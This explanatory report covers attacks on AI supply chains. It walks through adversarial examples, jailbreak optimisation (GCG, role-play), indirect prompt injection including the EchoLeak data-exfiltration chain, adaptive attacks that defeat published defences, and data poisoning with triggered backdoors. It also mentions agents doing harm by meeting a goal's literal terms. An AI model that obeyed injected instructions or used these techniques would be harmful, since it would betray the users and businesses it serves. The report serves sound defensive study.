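# Adversarial attacks and AI supply chain weaknesses, and how governments and industry address them together

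## The parts of an AI supply chain and the attacks on it

The AI supply chain is everything that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is built from or depends on: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave, fail or reveal information by manipulating its inputs, training or components. Researchers described early attacks in 2006, against programs that generated computer worm signatures, and in 2008, against spam filters. The field has grown quickly since. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,354 papers from 2021 to July 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

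Most AI systems contain parts from many organisations, none of which can inspect all of the others' work, so governments and companies have begun to look for weaknesses together. They test models jointly, report flaws to one another, attach records of origin to files, share news of attacks, and write security requirements into guidance, law and purchase contracts.

### One assistant and its suppliers

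A furniture retailer, for example, wants an assistant to answer customers' questions and issue small refunds. It downloads a model instead of training one from scratch, and that model has a long supply chain.

The model's training text came from a great many website owners. A dataset publisher listed the addresses of their pages, and a model developer collected whatever was at those addresses. The developer trained the model to predict the next fragment of this text, then trained it further on example answers that people had written and on people's comparisons of rival answers, which a labelling contractor may have supplied. The developer then uploaded the weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets. Another user of the hub made a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower precision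 so that the model can run on cheaper machines. The retailer downloaded that copy.

Its engineers fine-tuned the model (trained it a little more) on old support conversations. They installed open-source packages to run it, and each package brought in others. They rented servers from a cloud provider, with accelerator chips whose maker also writes the drivers and firmware. They connected the model to the product manuals and the order database for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the customer's question. A help-desk company hosts the incoming email. Because the assistant can also send email and issue refunds, it is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account. The customer, who types a question, is at the far end of the chain.

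The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) divides the AI supply chain into six components, in guidance it revised in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Component | In the retailer's assistant | Suppliers | Risks the agencies name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Web text, written answers, support conversations, manuals | Website owners, dataset publisher, labelling contractor, the retailer | Poisoned data; exposure of training data |
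| Models | The downloaded weights and their packaging | Developer, the user who made the copy, model hub | Hidden changes to the weights; malicious code in the file |
| Software | Packages that load and run the model | Package maintainers | Flaws in libraries; packages with look-alike names |
| Infrastructure | Rented servers, storage and networks | Cloud provider | Mostly conventional weaknesses; new protocols between machines |
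| Hardware | Accelerator chips | Chip maker | Added points of attack in drivers and firmware |
| Third-party services | The hosted help desk | Help-desk company | The provider's own breaches; resources it shares among tenants |

The boundaries between these parts are not strict. A cloud provider sells both infrastructure and a service, and NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand page for the same guidance, lists five items because it counts infrastructure and hardware as one. A customer's question is not a component, but the agencies include attacks through inputs under models, reasoning that developers have to build in some resilience to strange inputs before the system is deployed.

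### How NIST classifies attacks

The six components show where an attack can enter. NIST's taxonomy is a widely usable reference for what the attacker wants and must be able to do. Its 2025 edition added material on agents and supply chain attacks. It also added an index of numbered attack types, which Vassilev explained in a presentation lets people refer to a single attack precisely. The Australian agency and its partners use this index throughout their guidance.

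Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by five properties. The first is the kind of system attacked. Predictive AI, such as a spam filter, assigns a label or a number to an input, while generative AI, such as the retailer's assistant, produces text, images or other content. The second is the stage of the life cycle. An attacker can interfere during training, which includes fine-tuning, or after deployment, when the system handles live inputs.

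An attacker may try to break the assistant's availability, for instance by making it work through a long, pointless task before every reply. An attacker may also try to break its integrity, for instance by making it give customers a link to a fake login page. A privacy attack extracts information, such as another customer's address, the training data or the model's weights. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions to obtain harmful output.

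Attackers also differ in their level of access. Any customer can send queries, but an attacker with more access may control some of the training data, the model itself, or a resource the system reads while running, such as a web page. For predictive systems, the taxonomy also covers control of the source code and of the labels on training examples.

Finally, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its training data, architecture and settings, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Because the retailer uses a downloaded model, anyone can download the same weights and practice an attack in private. They would lack only the fine-tuning data and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the retailer places before each conversation. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the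 share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal. A low rate against a black-box attacker gives little assurance that the model would resist an attacker who has the weights.

Five attack types need definitions before they go on this grid:

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output.
- A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse.
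- Indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking, works through instructions hidden in a web page, email, file or tool result that an AI system reads and then obeys. The usual victim is the user, who never sees them.
- Data poisoning means placing malicious material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves.
- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input.

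| Attack | System | Stage | Goal | Access and knowledge | NISTAML identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Predictive | Deployment | Integrity | Control of the input, or queries; white-box to black-box | .022, .025 |
| Jailbreak | Generative | Deployment | Misuse | Queries; black-box can suffice | .018 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Generative | Deployment | Availability, integrity, privacy | Control of something the system reads; black-box can suffice | .015 |
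| Extraction of training data, prompts or models | Both | Deployment | Privacy | Queries; prior knowledge helps | .031 to .035, .038 |
| Data poisoning | Both | Training | Availability, integrity | Control of some training data; need not know the model | .012, .013, .024 |
| Backdoor through data | Both | Training, with the trigger at deployment | Integrity; in generative systems also privacy and misuse | Control of some training data and of a later input | .021, .023 |
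| Model poisoning | Both | Training, or before the customer receives the model | Availability, integrity | Control of the model or its training code | .011, .026, .051 |
| Malicious or impersonated model file | Both | Between training and deployment | Any | Ability to publish or replace a file; need not know the model | Part of .05, for malicious files |
| Compromised package or agent tool | Both | Any | Any | Control of the package or tool | None of its own |
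| Weakness in a service, chip or shared platform | Both | Any | Any | Varies with the weakness | None of its own |

The entries at the bottom are thin because of the taxonomy's scope. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. The Australian agency and its partners therefore attach NIST identifiers to risks in data and models but not to those in the other four components. Malicious code in a model file is a borderline case. The agencies file it under NIST's supply chain heading, though it can run without exploiting anything the model has learned. Some attacks involve both the platform and the model. A person who tampers with training software can poison the resulting model, and researchers have recovered model details from a chip's electromagnetic emissions.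 So a company that tested its assistant against every numbered attack could still have it compromised by a malicious software package. The index also needs some care in use, since NIST recorded an error on its first page in June 2025, according to the publication record for Vassilev and colleagues.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and agents that attack unasked

The subject here is attacks on AI systems, as distinct from attacks that people carry out using AI and harm that AI agents do to others without anyone asking them to. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, for example, is attacking the recipient, not the chatbot. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a set of cybersecurity guidelines, has separate areas for securing AI systems, thwarting AI-enabled attacks and using AI in defence.

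Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI overlap when the criminal has to jailbreak the chatbot before it will write the email. They also overlap when attackers automate the search for jailbreaks, using one model to propose inputs, another to receive them and a third to judge the results.

The draft profile has no separate area for agents that do harm without being told to. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from January 2026, covers them along with hostile data and insecure models. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models. Its request includes models that harm security with no adversarial input, for example by meeting the literal terms of a goal in a way the person who set it never intended. Nobody has attacked the agent in such a case, but it may damage a model hub or cloud provider that other AI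 systems depend on, and investigators may not know at first whether an outsider hijacked it. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the replies to the request, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident do not suit an authorised agent that causes harm.

### Who holds which evidence

The retailer's assistant might begin to approve refunds whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase. As deployer, the retailer holds the conversations, the documents the software retrieved and the payment records, so it can establish what happened and when. But the cause may lie in the model's weights, which the retailer has no good way to read. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights as they would audit open-source code. Even the deployer's own records can mislead.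 The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, told NIST that people across industries lend agents their own passwords and access keys, after which nobody can tell from the logs whether the agent or the person acted. If the assistant issued refunds through a clerk's account, investigators would probably suspect the clerk first.

The model developer knows what data it collected and how it trained the model, and it can compare the retailer's file with the original weights. But a quantised copy will differ from the original even if nobody has tampered with it, so a difference does not prove tampering. The developer also does not see how people use a model once they have downloaded it. If the retailer had paid to query a model on the developer's servers, the developer could have watched for the same phrase across all its customers.

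A model hub can see which account uploaded the copy, when the file last changed, what else that account has published and roughly how many people downloaded it. It cannot see the training or the assistant's conversations. Intelligence agencies may know who is behind the account, from sources they cannot make public. Cyber agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), can receive reports from victims in several industries and notice that they match. Neither kind of agency usually has the weights or the logs unless a company hands them over.

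Government testers have a different kind of evidence, because CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, can compare models from competing developers who would not show them to each other. That evidence helps outsiders only if the testers publish it. According to an Associated Press report in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, Congress began asking in August 2026 why the US centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it appears as CAISI in documents from before the change.

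Somebody has to join these records to trace the odd phrase to a backdoor, the backdoor to an uploader, and the uploader to the other victims. Several existing tools help with parts of this work. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of where, from what and by which process someone built a file, would let the retailer identify whose copy it has. An SBOM for AI (also AIBOM) extends the software bill of materials, a machine-readable component list, to models, datasets and other AI parts. Other companies could use it to check whether they run the same copy. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it once a fix is available or a deadline passes. This lets the retailer warn the developer without first publicizing the flaw to attackers.

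Sharing information about attacks matters more here than in some other branches of security because proofs of security are scarce. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues find no comparable information-theoretic proofs for the machine learning methods in common use. Defenders therefore adopt what has worked so far, and news of a successful attack is often the best evidence they will get. Companies seem to want more sharing. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) lists help with information-sharing among the roles that respondents to CAISI's request saw for government.

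### Who bears the cost

Incentives are the other difficulty. Suppose a safeguard costs a supplier *c* a year and lowers the yearly probability of a breach by *p*. A breach would cost the supplier *s* and each of its *n* customers *d*. A supplier that considers only its own losses buys the safeguard if *c* < *ps*, but the safeguard is worth buying for everyone together if *c* < *p*(*s* + *nd*).

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a safeguard costs $50,000 and removes a 2% annual risk of a breach that would cost the supplier $500,000. It would save the supplier only $10,000 a year on average, so the supplier declines it. But if the same breach would also cost 1,000 customers $20,000 each, the safeguard would save them an average of $400,000 a year. The volunteer who uploads a quantised copy of a model is an extreme case, because he has almost nothing of his own at stake. Large developers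 and hubs have reputations to lose, which narrows the gap between their losses and their customers'. Contracts can narrow it further, though a retailer that downloads a free file has nobody to negotiate with. The Australian agency and its partners advise buyers to write security requirements and shared responsibilities into contracts, noting that unclear responsibilities can leave gaps in security.

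Common suppliers also make failures coincide. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, warned NIST of correlated failure across agents that share a foundation model (a general model on which others build their products), with a total risk perhaps orders of magnitude above the risk per agent. Some of that difference comes from the number of agents, since 10,000 carry more risk than one even if they have nothing in common. Sharing a model changes the timing of failures. If 10,000 companies each face an independent 1% chance of failure in a year, about 100 fail every year, give or take ten or so. If they all depend on one model with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, none fail in most years, but in a bad year all 10,000 need help at the same time. A developer that hosts the model can repair it for all of them at once, but companies that have downloaded it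 must each hear of the flaw and replace their own copy.

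## Attacks through a system's inputs

Anyone who can show an AI system a picture or send it a message can attack it, without access to any of its suppliers. Researchers developed much of the mathematics of these attacks by studying image classifiers. A good deal of it also applies to language models, but the known methods for proving a classifier safe do not.

### How tiny changes fool a classifier

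Suppose the furniture retailer also uses a predictive model to sort photographs from customers who report broken deliveries. The model labels each item "damaged" or "undamaged". A customer with an undamaged chair wants the label "damaged", so he alters his photograph in a way that a clerk would not notice.

Let *x* be the photograph, written as a list of pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1, and let *y* be its correct label. The model *f* turns *x* into a prediction, and the loss *L* is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from *y*. The customer looks for a perturbation δ, a small number to add to each pixel, that solves this problem:

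maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the whole change, and ε is the largest change the customer thinks will go unnoticed. Researchers often use the maximum norm, under which no single pixel may change by more than ε. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to make the loss small, while the attacker adjusts only the input, to make the loss large.

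A linear classifier is simple enough to attack by hand. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. In this example, a total above zero means "undamaged". The customer wants a lower total, so he darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, changing each by ε = 0.05.

| Pixel | Weight | Brightness | Contribution | Altered brightness | New contribution |
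|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.70 | −1.40 | 0.75 | −1.50 |
| Total | | | 0.90 | | 0.50 |

In symbols, *w*·(*x* + δ) = *w*·*x* + *w*·δ, and the customer lowers the total most by setting δ = −ε sign(*w*). The total then falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.05 × 8 = 0.40. To push the total below zero, he would need an ε above 0.90/8 = 0.1125. That is about 29 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, a change a clerk would probably notice.

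Real photographs have many more than four pixels. Suppose the weights keep the same average size and the contributions of ordinary pixels partly cancel, like random coin tosses. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. The attacker's changes all push the same way, so their effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels. At 40,000 pixels (200 by 200), the total is about 90 and the attacker can lower it by 80,000ε. An ε of 0.0012, less than a third of one step of brightness, is then enough. The coin-toss assumption favors the attacker, but for any classifier whose margin grows more slowly than its number of pixels, the change needed per pixel shrinks as images get larger.

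Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this linear explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and argued that deep neural networks behave linearly enough to share the weakness. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss: δ = ε sign(∇ₓ*L*). One neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of around 63–69% on such images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for ε from 2 to 32.

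This explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks respond along the line from a normal image to its adversarial version and found more bends there than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that the network is roughly linear around the image. So linearity may not be the main reason deep networks are vulnerable, even though it explains why the attack takes little computation.

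### When the attacker cannot see the model

The customer cannot see the weights of the retailer's model. If the model returns a confidence score, he can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the photograph and seeing how the score changes, though this takes many queries and the retailer might notice them. He can also find or train a substitute model, attack it in private, and submit the resulting photograph to the retailer.

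The arithmetic above suggests why the second method works. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the retailer's for only 60% of the pixels, regardless of the weights' size. The attack then pushes the total the right way on those pixels and the wrong way on the other 40%, which leaves a fifth of the full effect. In the 40,000-pixel photograph, the customer needs an ε five times as large, which is still less than two steps of brightness. Models that learn the same task from similar pictures can easily have matching signs for that many pixels.

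Attacks on language models also transfer. After a public competition to hijack AI agents, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported that some families of attacks worked across many models and situations, perhaps because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true, so attackers have reason to practise on the most robust model available.

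Attackers have less control in the physical world, because distance, light and camera angle all alter the input. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed speed-limit signs, made without access to the model, that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on a range of commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than academic tests had suggested. Part of the reason may be that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after one correct reading. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from these systems must therefore fool the camera in practically every frame.

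### Robust training and certified bounds

The most direct defence for a classifier is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. For each image *x* with correct label *y*, they search for the change δ, of size at most ε, that causes the highest loss. They then choose the weights θ to minimise the average of these losses, max *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. If the search takes ten gradient steps per image, training needs roughly eleven times the usual computation. The model also usually loses some accuracy on unaltered images, and it gains protection only against the kind of change used in training.

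A certified bound is a proof that no change below a given size can alter the label. For the four-pixel classifier, the total cannot reach zero while 8ε is less than 0.90, so every ε below 0.1125 is safe. Deep networks need more elaborate methods, such as randomised smoothing, in which the software classifies many copies of the photograph with random noise added and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label would get a share *p* of all votes, with *p* above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can overturn the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, that length is 0.58. Spread evenly over 40,000 pixels, that is 0.0029 each, less than one step of brightness.

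To get this guarantee, the retailer would have to run the model perhaps thousands of times per photograph and accept more mistakes on noisy copies. The guarantee also doesn't cover a customer who sends a picture of somebody else's broken chair. The difficulty is worse for language, because nobody has a norm that separates harmless rewordings of a request from harmful ones.

### Jailbreaks

A user who wants forbidden output from a language model faces much the same optimisation problem, except that he cannot change a word by a small amount such as 0.05. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One automated method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens *S* to a forbidden request *x* and searches for the string that makes a fixed, agreeable opening to the model's reply, *y*\*, most likely. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language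 Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) expresses this as minimising −log *p*(*y*\* | *x*, *S*). GCG exploits language models' tendency to continue as they began, which makes a refusal unlikely after an agreeable opening.

GCG takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a string of only 20 tokens, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*. People often do better by hand. They recast the request as fiction, play a role or disguise the words, and then adjust their approach based on the model's reply. These tricks can work because a model's refusals are tendencies it learned from examples, and the developer cannot supply an example of every way to phrase a request.

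### Instructions hidden in data

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by the attacker's aim, though many people use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak targets the developer's rules about content. In a direct prompt injection, a user overrides the instructions of the business that deployed the model, for example by persuading a retailer's assistant to ignore its refund limit. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves instructions where the assistant will read them and may never interact with it directly.

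This works because the model receives the system prompt, the customer's question, passages from the manuals and the contents of an email as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned to tend to treat the parts differently. Nothing in the software prevents it from following an instruction that appears in the wrong part.

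Databases once had a similar flaw, called SQL injection after the language used for database commands. Attackers typed commands into a form where the programmer expected a name, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's text goes in. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this fix does not work for prompt injection because ordinary language, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates commands from data. They cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably taught models to separate the two. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises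 Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

Attackers are already trying indirect prompt injection on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched a store of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month and found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint found pages with complete payment instructions for any AI agent able to make payments. Neither company saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought that templates shared across sites suggested organised tools. These findings don't measure how many agents obeyed the injected instructions.

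### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a deployed assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) retraces the path from email to leaked data.

The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions are worded as if for the human reader, and Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through. The attack takes effect when the employee asks Copilot about something confidential and the retrieval software fetches the email along with internal documents. Copilot then follows the email's instructions and puts confidential details in the web address of an image, using a format that Microsoft's link filter misses. The employee's program tries to load the image as soon as the answer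 appears, without a click. The program accepts images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service fetches outside pages on request. That service sends the image's address, including the confidential details, to the attacker's server.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had to do nothing. It disclosed the flaw in June and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. That claim seems too strong, because the only known theft was a demonstration and Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, had already seen the same kind of leak in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in that the victim did not have to click anything.

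Willison describes the underlying danger as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The retailer's assistant has all three, since it can look up orders, read strangers' emails and write its own. Security researchers keep finding more ways to attack such systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026.

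### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

EchoLeak got past a classifier meant to catch it. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, studied how often attacks would get past defences if attackers designed their inputs around them. They tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

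Their automated attackers all worked in a loop. They proposed an input, scored the system's response, then kept and revised the most promising attempts. One version used gradients, and another used reinforcement learning to improve the attacking model itself. A search version had one language model rewrite past attempts while another graded them, for up to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

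Researchers tested most of the injection defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The table gives the results for seven defences that developers can add to an existing model. The last column shows how well the agent still does ordinary work with the defence switched on, measured as the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks it completed.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
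|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Classifier screens text | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier screens text | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
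| PIGuard | Classifier screens text | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary screening service | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and flags repeated actions | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case. Among the jailbreak defences, Circuit Breakers failed in 100% of cases and RPO, an optimised system prompt, in 96% to 98%. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test prompt and checks whether the model can still repeat it. The attackers learned to redefine the model's task while leaving the key intact.

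Fixed tests had overrated these defences because the attacks they used were older than the defences. Some developers had trained on examples similar to the test attacks, and others had used standard attack programs without adjusting them to the defence. Even against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Jain, Hartmann and Li found something similar in *Adaptive Adversaries*. In their 21 scenarios, attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time if only their first message counted.

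The high percentages count scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, but most individual attempts failed. In one human challenge against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model. Yet across 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, the participants together broke every one, while the search broke 69%. A retailer that logged each hostile message could therefore see a low success rate and still be compromised. Nasr and colleagues also say that the prompting defences add no robustness, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Since they ran the search once per scenario and its results varied a good deal, that may be a real gain or partly luck.

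Text screening disrupts legitimate work more than its results justify. With Protect AI or PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed barely half as many tasks as it did undefended, because the classifiers flagged harmless text. Making them less strict would recover some of those tasks but presumably let more attacks through. Nasr and colleagues would still keep the classifiers as one of several defenses because they stop careless attackers.

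### Replies in 2026

Later work has repeated the pattern. The developers of JBShield, a jailbreak detector that reads a model's internal activity, reported 0% success for attackers who adapted GCG to it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found that ordinary GCG failed, but then evaded the detector by adding the detector's scores to the attack's objective.

Training on attacks has given mixed results. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, possibly because a large collection can be one attack repeated. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues say that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when trained on attacks generated afresh during training. *CoER* (2026) applies that lesson to agents by training an attacker and a defender against each other. *RAISED* (2026) also trains the model,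 and it tried an adaptive attack. The attacking program never earned a reward against most combinations of model and defence, so it had nothing to learn from, and *RAISED* does not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

Developers also train models to rank instructions, so that the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks any document. This takes extra training and can make the model ignore instructions the user wants it to follow, such as a checklist in a shared file. On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model with such a ranking, existing attacks still succeeded 68% and 75% of the time on two benchmarks that Narisetty and colleagues cite.

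They also cite figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, against adaptive injections in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The lower figure of 63.0% suggests that some tasks were much harder to hijack than others, but it is still a poor result for an agent that reads thousands of emails.

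*MINE* (2026) removes suspicious passages from documents before the model reads them. Its developers report that it was the only defence that stayed usable against an attack they designed with full knowledge of their filter. Some other defences resisted the attack only by discarding the surrounding document, and MELON's accuracy fell to 9.8% in one test. But other attackers may try harder to break MINE than its developers did, and the developers' attack used two planted passages rather than hundreds of rounds of revision.

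*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used hundreds of rounds of attacks against nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only an output filter in ordinary application code held, letting no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is fast and costs little to run, but the test's secrets had been planted in advance, so the programmers could know what to look for. EchoLeak's link filter also checked output, and it failed because its designers had not thought of one format. An output filter would be good at keeping the retailer's system prompt private, but it would struggle to judge whether a refund was legitimate.

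### Limiting what an agent may do

If a model cannot reliably tell instructions from quoted text, designers can limit what the system can do when the model confuses the two. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, recommends safeguards outside the language model that constrain the system's actions. It advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text a model reads can use any tool the model can call.

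The strictest designs apply a rule from the 1970s that a program may not authorise a sensitive action after reading untrusted data. CaMeL, a system by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, fixes its plan from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. Separate software then carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from. An email to the retailer's assistant could still contain an instruction to refund $900, but if the customer had asked only about a delivery date, the plan would not include a refund. Progent takes a lighter approach and checks each tool call against a list of permissions.

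These designs make agents less flexible. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Developers must also rewrite the agent around CaMeL. Progent can be added to existing agents, but a language model may write its permissions, and an attacker can try to influence that model. An agent cannot settle its plan beforehand when the task depends on a document's contents, such as a customer's email specifying which item to replace. The retailer could have a clerk approve each such action, but this would take up the clerk's time.

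Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their study because these defences would have blocked the attacks by design in most of the chosen scenarios. As a result, the strongest defences have had the least adversarial testing. Narisetty and colleagues began to fill this gap by testing Progent with a small open model. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues used a single hand-written template on a weak model, and they present the result as one data point. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) gives a reason to expect more from this approach: the defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to rely on things the attacker cannot easily change, such as a record of where text came from.

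These systems depend on someone making that record correctly. Most of them trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text unknowingly marks it as trusted. FIDES, another system of this kind, treats text as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Restricting an assistant's actions also doesn't prevent it from making false statements. An assistant that cannot send email or issue refunds can still repeat a lie it read on a web page.

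## Poisoned training data and models with hidden triggers

Attackers can also tamper with what a model learns, months or years before any customer uses it. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues) gives a simple example from road-sign recognition. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one "speed limit sign". The trained classifier still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes its tests. But anyone who knows about the yellow square can make the classifier misread a stop sign by putting a yellow square sticker on it.

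### How a few examples change a model

A developer chooses the weights θ that make the average loss over the training data as small as possible. With *n* clean examples and *k* poisoned ones, that average is

[Σ *L*(*f*θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + Σ *L*(*f*θ(*x*ⱼ ⊕ *t*), *y*\*)] / (*n* + *k*)

The first sum covers the clean examples and the second covers the poisoned ones, in which the attacker has added a trigger *t* to the input and replaced the correct answer with *y*\*. When *n* is far larger than *k*, the clean examples outweigh the poisoned ones on ordinary inputs. But hardly any clean example contains the trigger, so the clean data has little effect on what the model does when the trigger is present. Training can therefore reduce both sums at once, producing a model that behaves as usual unless the input contains *t*.

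Some poisoning works without a trigger. An attacker who only wants to degrade the furniture retailer's damage classifier could mislabel photographs at random. That would take many photographs, because models trained on web data tolerate a lot of random error, and the retailer would probably notice the falling accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the answer in one chosen case, such as a particular chair that the classifier always calls "damaged". A backdoor is more flexible, because the attacker can add the trigger to any photograph.

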